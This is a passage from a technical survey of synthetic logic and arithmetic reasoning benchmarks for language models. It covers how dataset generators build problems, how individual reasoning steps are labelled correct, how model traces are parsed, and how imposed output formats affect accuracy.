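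If "not b" instead means that b is false, forward chaining can miss valid conclusions. From "b if a" and "b if not a", classical logic concludes b, because a must be either true or false. Forward chaining can't apply either rule until it has established whether a is true. ProofWriter counts a fact as true only if it is given or a rule with true conditions derives it, so b would be "unknown".

Finding every classical consequence can take a lot of computation. *Pushing the Limits of Rule Reasoning in Transformers through Natural Language Satisfiability* (2021) shows that RuleTaker's rules, with this kind of negation, can express any 3SAT problem. 3SAT is the problem of deciding whether all the conditions in a list, each offering three alternatives, can hold together. It is NP-complete, and no known algorithm solves every case in polynomial time. *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data*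 (2022), which introduced the SimpleLogic dataset, uses only definite clauses on the grounds that general propositional reasoning is NP-complete.

When there is a fixed list of constants, grounding can remove "for all". Full first-order logic, with "there is some" and function terms, has no such list. Lee, Liaw and Yogatama (2025) note in *FOL-Pretrain* that it is semi-decidable: a procedure can confirm that any valid formula is valid, but no procedure can confirm invalidity in all cases. A program that finds no proof may just not have searched for long enough.

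*Saturation-Driven Dataset Generation for LLM Mathematical Reasoning in the TPTP Ecosystem* (Quesnel and Sileo, 2025) uses the theorem prover E to derive consequences from standard mathematical axioms, but has to stop it after a set time. The labels come from a second prover, Vampire, and are certain only when it finishes within its own time limit. *LogicSkills* (2026) instead restricts its formulas to two variables, which keeps them in a decidable fragment of first-order logic.

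A generator can also use a richer language and keep its problems easy for a program to solve by controlling which proofs exist. ScaleLogic starts with plain if-then rules and adds conjunction, negation, disjunction and "for all" one at a time. Because it builds a single proof for each conclusion, a program can solve any of its problems in time linear in the size of the proof. Models still needed more training as the language grew. The number of training steps needed to reach 90% accuracy rose with proof depth *D* roughly as *D*^1.05 for plain if-then rules and *D*^2.60 for the full language. Doubling the depth therefore about doubled the training steps for if-then rules and multiplied them by about six for the full language.

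### How the datasets developed

RuleTaker set the pattern for these problems in 2020. Its generator samples up to 16 facts and 9 rules, derives everything that follows, and discards the problem if no proof is deep enough. It then picks questions at each depth and turns the problem into English with templates. Clark and colleagues trained models to answer only true or false, so the output didn't show how a model had reached its answer.

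ProofWriter added the proofs. Tafjord and colleagues trained models to write them and stored every possible proof of every derivable fact. Some questions have more than 3,000 proofs, so comparing a model's steps with a single reference proof could reject many valid steps.

SimpleLogic (2022) restricted the language to grounded definite clauses, and researchers used it to study shortcuts. *Language Models Are Greedy Reasoners* (Saparov and He, 2022) introduced PrOntoQA, whose sentences follow a simple grammar so that a program can translate a model's steps back into logic. Each problem describes a chain of categories, such as cats, carnivores and mammals, and places an individual in one of them. A typical proof goes from "Fae is a cat" to "Fae is a carnivore" to "Fae is not herbivorous". The only inference is applying a general rule to an individual, and each question has a unique proof. "Not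 herbivorous" can be treated as an ordinary fact, because no rule depends on failing to derive something. Some versions use fictional categories so that a model can't answer from general knowledge.

Juran and colleagues' generator covers fifteen logics, including modal logic (which deals with necessity and possibility), constraint puzzles and planning. A checker that shares no code with the generator verifies a certificate for each problem. If the premises neither prove nor contradict a statement, the certificate contains countermodels, which are small worlds that all satisfy the premises, with the statement true in one and false in another. The world where it is false shows that the premises don't prove the statement, just as a closed set that excludes the goal shows that the goal can't be proved. In a test of 540 certificates from nine of the logics, the checker accepted them all and caught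 every deliberate corruption that made a certificate invalid.

The same researchers also measured how many steps appear in every proof of a problem, and the results give another reason to prefer Horn rules. Suppose a problem has a fact a and five rules leading from a to b, b to c, and so on to f. If a solver can only apply rules to facts, every proof of f contains the same five steps. If it can also merge two rules into one, such as "if a then c", there are 42 minimal proofs, and no step appears in all of them. In ProofWriter's depth-5 questions, an average of 4.74 steps appear in every proof. The average is 2.08 in depth-5 problems from FLD×2, a deduction corpus with more kinds of inference. These counts depend on which inferences the researchers allow. A model can merge rules in its trace whatever the dataset's rules are, so it may reach the right answer without writing a step the researchers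 counted as mandatory.

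## What it means for a step to be correct

Even when an executor computes every value in a problem exactly, those values don't determine which steps of a trace are correct. In the earlier arithmetic instance, S1 = 7 and S2 = 3, and the rules give S3 = 10, S4 = 7, S5 = 70 and S6 = 63. Suppose a model miscalculates S4 as 8, then multiplies it by 10 and writes S5 = 80. The multiplication is right, but 80 is not the value of S5. Researchers have to choose whether the step label records that the multiplication is right or that the value is wrong.

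### Reference values and the model's own values

A reference-value label marks a step correct if its number matches the executor's number for the original problem. An own-value label marks a step correct if its number is what the problem's rule for that step gives when applied to the model's earlier numbers, right or wrong. Both traces below start with the correct value S3 = 10 and then contain the same mistake at S4.

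| Trace | Model writes | Executor's value | Value from the model's own numbers | Reference-value label | Own-value label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | S4 = 8 | 7 | 10 − 3 = 7 | incorrect | incorrect |
| A | S5 = 80 | 70 | 8 × 10 = 80 | incorrect | correct |
| A | S6 = 72 | 63 | 80 − 8 = 72 | incorrect | correct |
| B | S4 = 8 | 7 | 10 − 3 = 7 | incorrect | incorrect |
| B | S5 = 70 | 70 | 8 × 10 = 80 | correct | incorrect |
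| B | S6 = 63 | 63 | 70 − 8 = 62 | correct | incorrect |

Trace A has three incorrect steps by reference values and one by its own values. Trace B has one by reference values and three by its own values, and its final answer is right. A model that writes trace B may have computed 7 internally and written it incorrectly, but neither label can show whether it did.

*Faith and Fate* (Dziri, Lu and colleagues, 2023) names these patterns. S4 is a local error in both traces, because its operands are right and the calculation is wrong. The last two steps of trace A are propagation errors, which are correct calculations on wrong values. The last two steps of trace B are restoration errors, where the value is right but doesn't follow from the numbers before it.

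Own-value labels are useful for measuring how reliably a model performs a single step. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) ask models to keep a running total. They count an update as correct if it adds the right amount to the model's previous total, even if that total was wrong. Suppose the numbers to add are 5, −2 and 7, so the correct totals are 5, 3 and 10. A model that writes 5, 4 and 11 has made one bad update. With reference-value labels, both 4 and 11 would be incorrect, and so would every later total unless another mistake cancelled the first.

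An own-value label also has to specify whether it applies the problem's rule or the model's. Suppose a model writes S4 = S3 + S2 = 13 and adds correctly, but the problem requires subtraction. Panda and colleagues apply the problem's rule, so they label the step a wrong-operation error. Dziri and colleagues' test for a correct computation uses the operation and operands in the model's own trace, so the step passes. It also fits none of their error types, because its operands and calculation are right but its value is wrong.

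### The same choice in logic

The logic problem from earlier has facts a and b and the rules `c :- a, b`, `d :- c` and `e :- f`. Suppose a model asserts f, which is not derivable, and then writes "e, from f". Judged against the original problem, both lines are incorrect because neither f nor e is in the closure. Judged against the model's own lines, f is still incorrect because it has no support, but e is correct because it follows from f by a rule in the problem. This is the logical counterpart of trace A. If the model had instead written "d, from f", the line would resemble trace B, because d is derivable but no rule derives it from f.

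In logic, whether a step is correct also depends on how much reasoning a single line may contain. A model might go straight from a and b to d without stating the intermediate conclusion c. A checker that allows one rule per line rejects this step because no single rule permits it, while a checker that tests only whether d is derivable from the preceding lines, in any number of steps, accepts it.

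Before the first error, this more permissive check accepts exactly the facts in the closure, because adding a derivable fact to the given facts doesn't change what can be derived. After an underivable line, the check can also accept facts outside the closure. For example, once f is in the trace, e is derivable from the preceding lines even though it is not derivable from the problem.

### Why the labels agree on the first error

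In exact arithmetic, reference-value and own-value labels always mark the same step as the first error. The proof is by induction. Let v(t) be the executor's value for step t and m(t) the model's value, and suppose the rule for step t combines the results of steps a and b with an operation ∘.

1. A given value has no operands, so both labels compare it directly with the problem and agree.
2. Suppose that every step before t is correct under both labels. Then m(a) = v(a) and m(b) = v(b).
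3. The own-value label checks whether m(t) = m(a) ∘ m(b). By step 2, the right-hand side equals v(a) ∘ v(b), which is v(t).
4. The reference-value label checks whether m(t) = v(t). The two labels are therefore making the same comparison, and step t passes both or fails both.

The reference-value and own-value labels can disagree only after the first error, which both mark as wrong. This assumes that the model writes every operand before using it. If a model skips S4 and writes S5 = 70, the reference-value label can accept S5, but the own-value label can't be computed because there is no written value of S4 to check S5 against. Panda and colleagues count a skipped step as a separate type of error.

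With rounding, the proof fails at step 2, because m(a) is then only close to v(a). For example, a procedure with inputs 10 and 3 might divide 10 by 3, multiply the result by 3, and subtract that from 10. A model that keeps three decimal places writes 3.333, 9.999 and 0.001. With a tolerance of 0.1%, all three steps pass the own-value check. The first two also pass the reference check, but the third fails it, because the exact value is 0 and 0.001 is not within any percentage of 0. A step can also pass the reference check and fail the own-value check. Suppose the procedure divides 200 by 3 and then subtracts 66, and a model calculates with full precision but writes the results as 66.67 and 0.667. Both results are within 0.1% of the reference values, but the second fails the own-value check, because 66.67 − 66 is 0.67.

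Panda and colleagues' results show how much this matters. With a tolerance of 1% for both checks, Magistral Small completes an average of 75.6% of a procedure before its first mismatch with the reference values, but 85.1% before its first own-value error. In exact arithmetic these percentages would be equal. They are equal for Sarvam-30B, at 42.7%, so rounding seems to have little effect on where that model first goes wrong. At the stricter setting, Panda and colleagues also accept an own-value step that is within one unit of the last digit written, so that a model isn't penalised for writing few digits.

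### Labels after the first error

Some researchers leave correctness undefined after the first error because the definitions diverge there. *Verify to Amplify* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2026) defines a verifier as a function that takes a problem and a partial trace and decides whether the last step follows validly from what precedes it, assuming the earlier steps are correct. If an earlier step is faulty, the verifier may either accept or reject the last one. To locate the first error, one runs the verifier on longer and longer prefixes of the trace until it rejects a step.

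In *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs*, Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues (2025) also label the later steps, but with an additional category. They link each step to its premises, meaning only the earlier steps needed to verify it. A step that contains its own mistake is a native error, while one that is valid in itself but has an incorrect premise is an accumulation error.

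*Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models* (Chi and Wang, 2026) uses a simpler convention for training, labeling the first error and every step after it as incorrect. The table applies each approach to three lines that a model might write after S4 = 8. One of them computes the irrelevant value U = S1 × S2, which doesn't depend on S4.

| Labels | S5 = 80 | S5 = 70 | U = 21 |
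|---|---|---|---|
| Reference value | incorrect | correct | correct |
| Own value | correct | incorrect | correct |
| Mukherjee and colleagues | accumulation error | native error | correct |
| Chi and Wang (training) | incorrect | incorrect | incorrect |
| Balcan and colleagues | either | either | either |

A process reward model would therefore learn different things depending on which convention the labels follow. Chi and Wang's labels would train it to keep track of an earlier mistake even when the current line is sound, whereas own-value labels would train it to ignore that mistake.

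### Citing the right rule and premises

A line can have the right conclusion but give the wrong reason for it, as in "d, from f". A stricter definition therefore also requires the model to cite a rule that exists and premises that satisfy it. *LogiNumSynth* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses this definition for generated problems that combine logic with arithmetic. For example, a rule might be that if one person visits another, some score of the second person is three times a score of the first, minus nine. Models must end with a summary that gives each step's rule, premises and conclusion.

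This definition can detect problems that both value labels miss. In one example, a model needed to compute 4 × 6475 − 67 + 80 = 25,913 but wrote 26,047, the result of adding 67 instead of subtracting it. The last rule multiplied this number by 88, subtracted 96, and took the smaller of the result and −69. The answer is −69 with either number. The final line therefore matches the reference value and follows from the model's own numbers, but one of its premises is false. The trace scored 0.6 on process accuracy, Liu and colleagues' measure, with credit for three of its five conclusions.

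Requiring exact citations can also penalise sound reasoning. In another trace, all four conclusions were right, but the model left out one of the four facts behind one of them. Its process accuracy was 0.5, apparently because the final line, which used that conclusion, lost credit too. On problems with hard logic and easy arithmetic, Qwen3-32B gave the right answer 81.2% of the time but had a process accuracy of 15.0%. GPT-5 mini scored 99.4% and 92.5%. Some of Qwen's gap may come from invalid reasoning and some from careless citation, but process accuracy doesn't distinguish between them.

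### When there are several valid derivations

Comparing a trace with a single stored solution penalises valid steps that the solution doesn't include. Even the arithmetic instance has a second solution. Since S6 = S4 × S3 − S4, a model could compute S3 − 1 = 9 and then 7 × 9 = 63. The answer is right and each line is valid, but 9 is not among the executor's values. The model has departed from the instructions if they were to carry out a given procedure, but it has done nothing wrong if the task is to find S6.

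When the task is only to find the answer, a step's label should depend on whether the step is valid. Process accuracy meets this standard only in part. A trace that reaches the right answer through valid steps gets full marks, even if its path differs from the stored one. In one problem, the stored solution had five steps, including three to establish a relationship that the final rule needed. DeepSeek-R1 used a given fact instead, solved the problem in two steps, and scored 1.0. Matching the stored conclusions would have given it two out of five.

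If the final answer is wrong, however, process accuracy is the share of the stored solution's conclusions that the model derived correctly. If DeepSeek-R1 had made a single arithmetic slip in the last line of its shorter solution, it would have scored 0.2, because it had derived only one stored conclusion by then. A model that followed the stored path and made the same slip would have scored 0.8.

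Checking validity avoids this, but the checker then needs a complete set of permitted inferences. A checker that has only the four rules S3 to S6 would reject the line S3 − 1 = 9, just as a comparison with a stored list would, because it lacks the algebra that connects the line to S6.

### Validity and relevance

Balcan and colleagues note that a step can be valid under their definition without making progress towards an answer. A model could write U = 21, or derive c repeatedly, and never reach the goal even though every step is valid. A complete evaluation must therefore check both whether the steps are valid and whether the trace reaches the goal.

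In an arithmetic DAG, tracing back from the answer shows exactly which steps are relevant. In logic, a fact may be essential to one proof and useless in another, so relevance depends on which proof the model uses. Unlike validity, which depends only on what comes before a line, relevance also depends on what comes after it. It isn't always possible to tell in advance which facts a proof will need, so recording an unused line separately seems better than calling it an error.

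Chi and Wang do call some of these lines errors. In about 6% of their faulty training traces, the first error is a redundant step, which repeats a valid inference after the trace has established the conclusion.

### Planting an error at a known position

Instead of waiting for models to make mistakes, Chi and Wang create faulty traces in which they already know where the first error is. Each of their steps has supporting facts, a rule and a conclusion. They call a step prefix-valid if its conclusion is derivable, under the problem's rules, from the initial facts and the steps before it. They make a faulty trace as follows:

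1. Generate a correct trace and verify it with a symbolic prover, a program that determines what follows from a set of logical statements.
2. Choose a step in it and an error that suits the rule used there. For example, if exactly one of two statements is true and the first one is, the correct conclusion is that the second is false. The faulty step says that the second is true as well.
3. Treat the faulty conclusion as established and recompute every later step from it.
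4. Test whether the faulty conclusion is derivable from the original steps before it, and discard the trace if it is.

This procedure produces trace A when applied to the arithmetic instance with S4 as the chosen step and 8 as the wrong value. The final test is necessary because changing a line doesn't always make it wrong. For example, if a correct trace derives c and then d, replacing c with d in the first of those lines leaves a fact that can still be derived from a and b. A language model then turns the correct and faulty versions into English, using the same background story for both so that their wording differs as little as possible.

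The derivability test misses some kinds of error that Chi and Wang want to include. In 21% of the faulty traces, the first error is structural, such as a circular argument, a redundant step or a missing prerequisite, and that step's conclusion may well be true. In one example, the correct trace establishes that a baker called Monkey Buns makes animal-shaped pastries, and concludes from this that baking brings him joy. The faulty trace leaves out the line about pastries and goes straight to the conclusion. The missing line follows from facts already available, so the conclusion is still derivable from the preceding steps and counts as prefix-valid. Chi and Wang nevertheless label it as the first error, using a separate check on the order of dependencies. The remaining two steps are the same as in the correct trace and reach the right goal, but they get negative labels too. The dataset therefore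 combines a standard of derivability with a stricter standard for how a proof should be written.

Chi and Wang used the traces mainly to train process reward models, which improved at choosing answers to logic questions and at finding errors in mathematics, though their mathematics scores remained low. Chi and Wang also tested existing models on 100 traces of seven to ten steps, measuring how often a model found the first unsupported step (the first-error score) and how well it classified individual steps (the all-step score).

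| Model | First error | All steps |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 | 0.825 | 0.941 |
| GPT-5 | 0.575 | 0.866 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.333 | 0.608 |
| GPT-4o | 0.160 | 0.479 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.103 | 0.632 |

Chi and Wang conclude that locating the first error is more than ordinary step classification. The gap alone is weak evidence for this, because a gap of roughly this size would appear even if locating the first error required no separate skill. To locate an error in the third step, a model has to classify three steps correctly in a row. If it gets each step right 94.1% of the time and its mistakes are independent, it will do this 83% of the time, which is close to Gemini 3.1's score. For an error in the fifth step, the figure is 74%.

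The all-step score also depends on how the test labels steps after the first error. If the test follows the training convention, it counts them all as incorrect, whereas a judge that uses own-value labels would accept the recomputed steps because they follow from the planted error. On an eight-step trace with a miscalculation in the third step, that judge would locate the first error correctly but match only three of the eight labels.

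## Reading a model's steps without interpreting prose

To label a step, a checker must identify the value or fact the step asserts. A model outputs only text, so a program must first turn it into data such as "S4, subtraction, S3, S2, 7". Researchers get this data in four ways. They train a model to write only a formal trace, prompt a general model to follow a fixed format, have it write a graph that a program can run, or let it write freely and use a language model to translate the prose. The table shows how each method might record S4 = S3 − S2 from the earlier arithmetic instance. The graph uses JSON, a standard text format for structured data.

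| Route | The step as written | How a program reads it | Malformed output | Remaining source of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained formal trace | `S4 = S3 - S2 = 7` | Matches the whole line against a grammar | The program rejects it | A specialised model may not err as a general one does |
| Prompted fixed format | `L3, s4, 7` | Finds the start of the trace, then compares each line with the expected one | Counts as an error | Bad formatting looks like bad reasoning |
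| Executable graph | `{"id": "S4", "type": "op", "op": "sub", "inputs": ["S3", "S2"]}` | Parses the JSON and computes the nodes in order | The graph gives no result | The model may have reached its answer another way |
| Translated prose | "Taking 3 away leaves 7." | A language model rewrites it as a formal step | The translator usually returns something anyway | The translator may misread the step |

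The formats also record different information. The first line contains both the operands and the value, so a checker can compute either a reference-value or an own-value label. The second omits the operands, but the checker can look them up in the procedure the model was following. The graph node omits the value because the program computes it. A graph can therefore show that a model chose the wrong operation, but not that it subtracted incorrectly.

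### What a grammar provides

The first three routes avoid natural-language parsing, but a program still has to parse the output. It reads a small language with a known grammar, such as this one for the first line in the table:

```
trace = line, { line } ;
line  = name, " = ", name, " ", op, " ", name, " = ", integer, newline ;
name  = "S", digits ;
op    = "+" | "-" | "*" ;
```

The program either matches a line completely or rejects it. In an accepted line, the position of each item determines which name is the result, which operand comes first and what value the model claims. Every accepted line therefore has only one meaning, though it may be false. For example, `S4 = S3 - S2 = 8` is false if `S3 - S2` does not equal 8.

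A step written in symbols can still be ambiguous. If the grammar allowed `S5 - S4 - S3`, the line could mean (70 − 7) − 10 = 53 or 70 − (7 − 10) = 73, unless the designer also specified an order of operations.

A regular expression (a pattern for matching text) could read the formal line above just as well. The important difference is whether the pattern must account for every character. A pattern that searches prose for the first number after "S4" would skip "can't" in "S4 can't be 8, because 10 − 3 = 7" and extract 8, the value the sentence rules out.

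Extraction rules can be unreliable even for final answers. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, scored one stored set of Qwen3-8B's answers to 1,319 grade-school problems with three such rules. Taking the last number gave 90.37% accuracy, taking the number after a special marker gave 87.87%, and a looser search for answer phrases and equals signs gave 54.59%. Extracting every intermediate claim is presumably harder than extracting one number.

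PrOntoQA's simple grammar puts it between formal notation and free prose. Saparov and He's original parser marked any proof that didn't fit the grammar as incorrect. *Large Language Models' Reasoning Stalls* (McGinness and Baumgartner, 2025) accepts more wordings by using spaCy, a general language-processing library, to convert sentences into a standard form. Its program then looks for the required steps in order and discards everything else. This accepts more valid proofs, but a trace with a false step can also pass if all the required steps are present.

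### Following a fixed format

Researchers can train a small model from scratch on formal traces, as some have done with logs of A*, a path-finding algorithm. The model then learns no other way of writing. But it is also specialized, so its errors may reveal little about general models.

A general model has to learn the format from its prompt. In *L0-Reasoning Bench*, Sun, Hsieh and colleagues (2025) test this with short synthetic Python functions. The prompt contains a function, four examples of its execution on other inputs, and a new input. For each step of the execution, the model must write a line with the line number and the name and new value of any variable that changes. Each step is easy because the functions use only operations such as addition, equality tests, loops and changes to lists.

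Every correct trace starts with "L2,". The evaluation program finds that string in the response and compares what follows with the trace that Python produced. It records whether the whole trace matches and how many correct steps come before the first error. It doesn't grade steps after that error, because one mistake can send the model down the wrong branch or out of a loop too early, and the lines that follow then have no counterpart in the Python trace.

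A fixed format also makes traces easy to compare. Sun and colleagues sampled 31 traces for each problem and took the most frequent one, which raised QwQ-32B's accuracy from 86.6% to 96.1%. A program couldn't count prose traces this way, since two equivalent derivations rarely use the same words.

A drawback of exact matching is that it treats all deviations alike. GPT-4o wrote an average of 112.5 correct steps before its first error, and the full traces averaged 125.8 steps. Yet it completed only 76.4% of the traces, often because it skipped steps near the end. Exact matching gives these skips the same score whether the model lost its place or just started to summarise.

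DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B reasons at length before writing its trace, and it often failed to finish this reasoning within a limit of 20 times the length of the correct trace. It completed 3.8% of traces, compared with 11.3% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which starts on the trace immediately. The gap is therefore weak evidence of which model is better at executing code.

More examples in the prompt can help. Llama-3.1-70B completed 49.1% of the shortest traces with two examples and 75.5% with 32. But each example shows both the notation and how that particular function behaves, so we can't tell from the improvement how many of the earlier failures were only formatting errors.

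### Writing an executable graph

Senatorov and colleagues train four small models, with roughly two to four billion parameters, to write a computational graph as a JSON list. For arithmetic problems, a program checks that each node has the required fields, computes the nodes in topological order, and takes the last node's value as the answer. During training, a model gains two points for a well-formed graph and loses two for a malformed one, with further penalties if the program can't run the graph.

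Even after this training, invalid graphs can distort a comparison between models. Gemma 2 2B solved 57% of the iGSM problems, and Qwen3-4B solved 66%. Invalid graphs made up 94% of Gemma's failures but only 2% of Qwen's. If these figures describe the same outputs, about 40% of Gemma's graphs were invalid, but about 96% of its valid graphs gave the right answer, compared with about 66% of Qwen's.

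Gemma's valid graphs may have come mostly from easier problems, so 96% isn't a fair measure of its reasoning either. But a single score would obscure that the two models fail for different reasons, so malformed outputs should have their own category.

A graph may also have little to do with how the model reached its answer. Senatorov and colleagues prompted Qwen3-4B, without further training, to write a graph and then an answer to competition mathematics problems. The answers were right 89.06% of the time, but the graphs gave the right result only 13.65% of the time. After training, the figures were 29.82% and 29.37%. The gap closed mostly because the written answers became much worse, though the graphs also improved.

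They also tested the models on grade-school problems with redefined arithmetic operators. Qwen's graphs gave the right result 44.29% of the time, while its written answers were right 0.20% of the time. In 42.0% of cases, Qwen's written answer matched the answer to the original problem, so it had probably memorised many of those answers. The graph results don't show that Qwen understood the new definitions, because the program apparently applied them when it ran the graphs.

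### Translating free prose

Translation lets researchers study a model's ordinary writing. ARBOR is the strongest example of this approach. Li and colleagues use a language model, Qwen3.8-27B, to assign each step in a trace one of seven operations:

- **Derive:** add a result.
- **Assume:** try a hypothesis.
- **Verify:** check a result.
- **Prune:** reject a result or hypothesis.
- **Confirm:** commit to an answer.
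- **Restate:** repeat a result without deriving it again.
- **Meta:** make a remark with no content, such as "Let me see".

The translator also extracts the fact, value or action that the step is about, called its payload. "Bob lives in the fifth house" and "house 5's name is Bob" should produce the same payload. A deterministic program then adds each step to a tree of everything the model has derived, assumed and rejected. In one trace, a model looking for 24 tried (3 × 2) × (3 + 2) = 30 and rejected it. Three steps later it tried (2 × 3) × (2 + 3), and the program recognised this as a repetition despite the different wording.

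The translator labels fifteen steps at a time. It also receives the previous fifteen steps with the labels it gave them, and similar labeled steps from other traces. Li and colleagues run it five times and take the most common label. They force its output into valid JSON, so a confusing sentence doesn't cause a parsing failure. A grammar would reject such a sentence, but the translator gives it a label, which may be wrong.

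To measure how often this happens, they built reference labels for 46,984 steps in 120 traces. A stronger language model labeled the steps, other models relabeled them from written rules, and people resolved the disagreements. The headline accuracy of 0.89 or above treats some different labels as equivalent, usually because the distinction doesn't affect the tree. Stricter measures give lower figures:

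| Task | Equivalent labels accepted (%) | Exact label (%) | Exact payload (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PlanBench (planning) | 89.3 | 81.3 | 79.7 |
| ZebraLogic (logic puzzles) | 93.7 | 90.1 | 78.4 |
| 24 Game (arithmetic search) | 95.1 | 93.3 | 84.8 |

The payload matters most for deciding whether a step is true, though some payload mismatches may be harmless. The figures could also be optimistic, because Li and colleagues developed the translator on the same 120 traces. All the traces came from Qwen3 models, and they say that another model family would require retuning and new validation.

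Zhong, Tanriverdi and colleagues (2026), in *VeryTrace*, warn that a model translating a reasoning trace may hide a mistake by keeping the translation consistent with the trace, for example by leaving out a constraint that the trace violates. They therefore have one model extract the facts and constraints from the problem alone before a second model translates the trace into lines such as `COMPUTE(x, "2 * 15", deps=[...])`. A program checks these lines for missing fields and references to later claims. If it finds an error, the model that wrote the trace gets a report and revises its reasoning. This can improve the answers, but a study of the model's errors would have to keep the first version.

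Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) break traces on grid puzzles into separate claims, because one sentence can contain several. Just stating the solution to a standard sudoku takes 81 claims. A program then checks the claims against the puzzle, but the researchers need extra categories for tentative claims and claims that no program can verify.

### How translation errors add up

If errors were independent, a translator with an accuracy of 0.89 per step would have about a 10% chance (0.89^20) of reading 20 steps correctly. The chance would be 37% at the 24 Game's accuracy of 0.951 and about 1% at PlanBench's payload accuracy of 0.797. For a 90% chance of reading all 20 steps correctly, the translator would need an accuracy of about 99.5% per step. ARBOR's reference traces are much longer, averaging about 390 steps.

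However, the errors are unlikely to be independent. On PlanBench, the translator mislabeled 8.2% of steps in all five runs. These errors were concentrated in four kinds of confusion, such as labeling an inference as narration. Majority voting can't correct a mistake that occurs in every run. The translator also receives its own earlier labels as context, so one mistake can lead to another.

If translation errors cluster in some traces, more traces can be translated without any errors. Suppose the translator is 99% accurate per step on half of the traces and 79% accurate on the other half. Its average accuracy is still 89%, but it would translate all 20 steps correctly in about 41% of traces, compared with 10% if its accuracy were 89% on every trace. The errors would fall mainly on traces whose style the translator handles poorly, so if one model wrote most of those traces, a comparison between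 models would be biased.

A misread step doesn't always change the conclusion. Four expert annotators reviewed a sample of the steps that ARBOR had flagged as reasoning failures and confirmed 110 of the 176 on which they reached a decision. Li and colleagues traced twelve disagreements with one annotator and attributed only three to the translator. Most of the others were about what counts as a failure or whether the model had really finished its reasoning.

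### Whether a forced format changes the reasoning

The first three routes require a format, which may impair the reasoning that researchers want to measure. *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) tested ten models with four formats, including JSON and XML. Asking for a format reduced accuracy on the six open-weight models by an average of 3.9 percentage points. Grammar-constrained decoding, which blocks any token that would break the format, reduced it by another 1.6 points. Three recent closed models lost almost no accuracy from the request alone, and sometimes improved.

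Enforcement can still fail badly. GPT-5.4-nano lost 59 points on mathematics problems when the software enforced XML. It often filled the answer field with placeholders such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints" instead of doing the calculation.

*Capacity, Not Format* (Fan, 2026) argues that the accuracy a model loses by answering in a structured format depends on how close it is to its limits. On hard competition problems, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored about 89% in both JSON and free prose. Claude Haiku 4.5 fell from 88.7% in prose to 52.5% in JSON, largely because its responses ran out of tokens. It scored 80.7% with a prose prompt that asked for the same detailed content, so the longer instructions explain only part of the drop. GPT-4o-mini lost 28 points even when Fan allowed enough tokens to prevent truncation.

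By contrast, Lee and colleagues found no loss for Haiku 4.5 on mathematics. Their problems were easier on average and their JSON format was much simpler, with one field for reasoning and one for the answer. Fan's format had separate fields for understanding the problem, known values, the approach, and each step with its verification. A testbed that requires a short line per step may therefore interfere less than one that requires an elaborate record.

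There is also disagreement about whether the request or its enforcement does the damage. Verma blames the decoder, whereas Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, find that enforcement doesn't hurt when the prompt and expected format stay the same. They also prove this for final answers. Suppose a model has already written its reasoning and would give the correct answer with probability *p*. At each token *t* of that answer, the software removes the forbidden options and divides the remaining probabilities by their total, *Z*ₜ, which is at most 1. The probability of the correct answer becomes

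*p* / (*Z*₁ × *Z*₂ × … × *Z*_T) ≥ *p*.

Suppose a model's answer is one token, and the model gives 60% probability to the correct answer, 20% to a wrong answer and 20% to malformed output. Blocking the malformed output raises the probability of the correct answer to 0.6 / 0.8 = 75%.

In this result, a correct but unreadable answer counts as wrong, so part of the benefit is only readability. Lee and colleagues tried to score the content regardless of its format. In their tests of open-weight models, enforcing the format increased the share of valid outputs from 55.7% to 92.2%, but accuracy fell from 57.3% to 55.7%. Without a format requirement, accuracy was 61.5%.

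The proof also assumes that the reasoning is already complete, whereas a formal trace puts the reasoning itself into the required format. Nguyen and colleagues show that a constraint on the reasoning can help or hurt, depending on which lines of reasoning it rules out. Senatorov and colleagues found both outcomes with graphs. On iGSM, whose problems come from graphs, the graph-trained models averaged 59%, compared with 32% for models that used reinforcement learning with free-form reasoning. On competition mathematics, the graph-trained models averaged 19% and the free-form models 61%. Memorised solutions may have helped the free-form models on the competition problems, but a format with six arithmetic operations is also a poor fit for much of algebra and geometry.

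Letting a model reason freely before it writes the formatted version recovers most of the lost accuracy, as both Lee and colleagues and Fan found. In Sun and colleagues' tests, Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed 95.1% of traces when it could think first and 86.1% when it couldn't. But the checker graded only the trace written afterward, so a testbed that uses this solution leaves the thinking itself unchecked.

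## Changing one source of difficulty at a time

A generator can make a problem harder in one respect without changing its rules. If accuracy then falls, that change may be the cause, and the step labels show where in the trace the failures begin. This is rarely possible with ordinary questions, because a hard question usually differs from an easy one in several ways.

Even in a generated problem, changing one feature often changes others. The arithmetic instance used earlier ends with S5 = 70 and S6 = 63. Adding the step S7 = S6 × S5 makes it one step longer, but it also raises the largest number from two digits to four (4,410). A model that fails on the longer version may have followed the steps incorrectly or multiplied incorrectly. Adding S7 = S6 − S5 = −7 instead would add a step without producing a large number.

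| Property varied | What tends to change with it | One way to separate them |
|---|---|---|
| Number of steps | Size of the numbers, length of the output | Compare problems whose values stay in the same range |
| Look-back | Size of the numbers, share of steps that affect the answer | Limit the values and make every result necessary |
| Irrelevant facts | Length of the problem | Compare with an equally long problem that needs every fact |
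| Logical language | Length of the problem, number of inferences | Compare problems of similar length |

### Longer procedures

Panda and colleagues give the most detailed results on length. They tested 15 open models, ranging from 1.5 billion parameters to 1.1 trillion (Kimi-K2.5), on procedures of 5 to 95 steps, in increments of 10. Each length has 5,500 of the 55,000 problems and the same mix of input ranges, operations and look-backs. Averaged over the models, the first answer was correct 63% of the time at 5 steps and 20% at 95. The results are from 2026 and include no commercial models.

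For the ten models that usually showed their working, the researchers also measured the share of a procedure that a model completed before its first error. With own-value labels, this share fell from 88.8% at 5 steps to 28.4% at 95. Comparing each step directly with the executor's values gave higher figures, 94.7% and 36.1%. This seems odd, because the direct comparison also penalises rounding carried over from earlier steps and so should be stricter.

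The paper's appendix on step checking resolves this. The direct comparison allows a difference of 1%, while the own-value check allows only its usual 0.1%. Averaging the ten models' published results over all lengths separates the two effects:

| Share of steps before the first error | 0.1% tolerance | 1% tolerance |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison with the executor's values | 44% | 57% |
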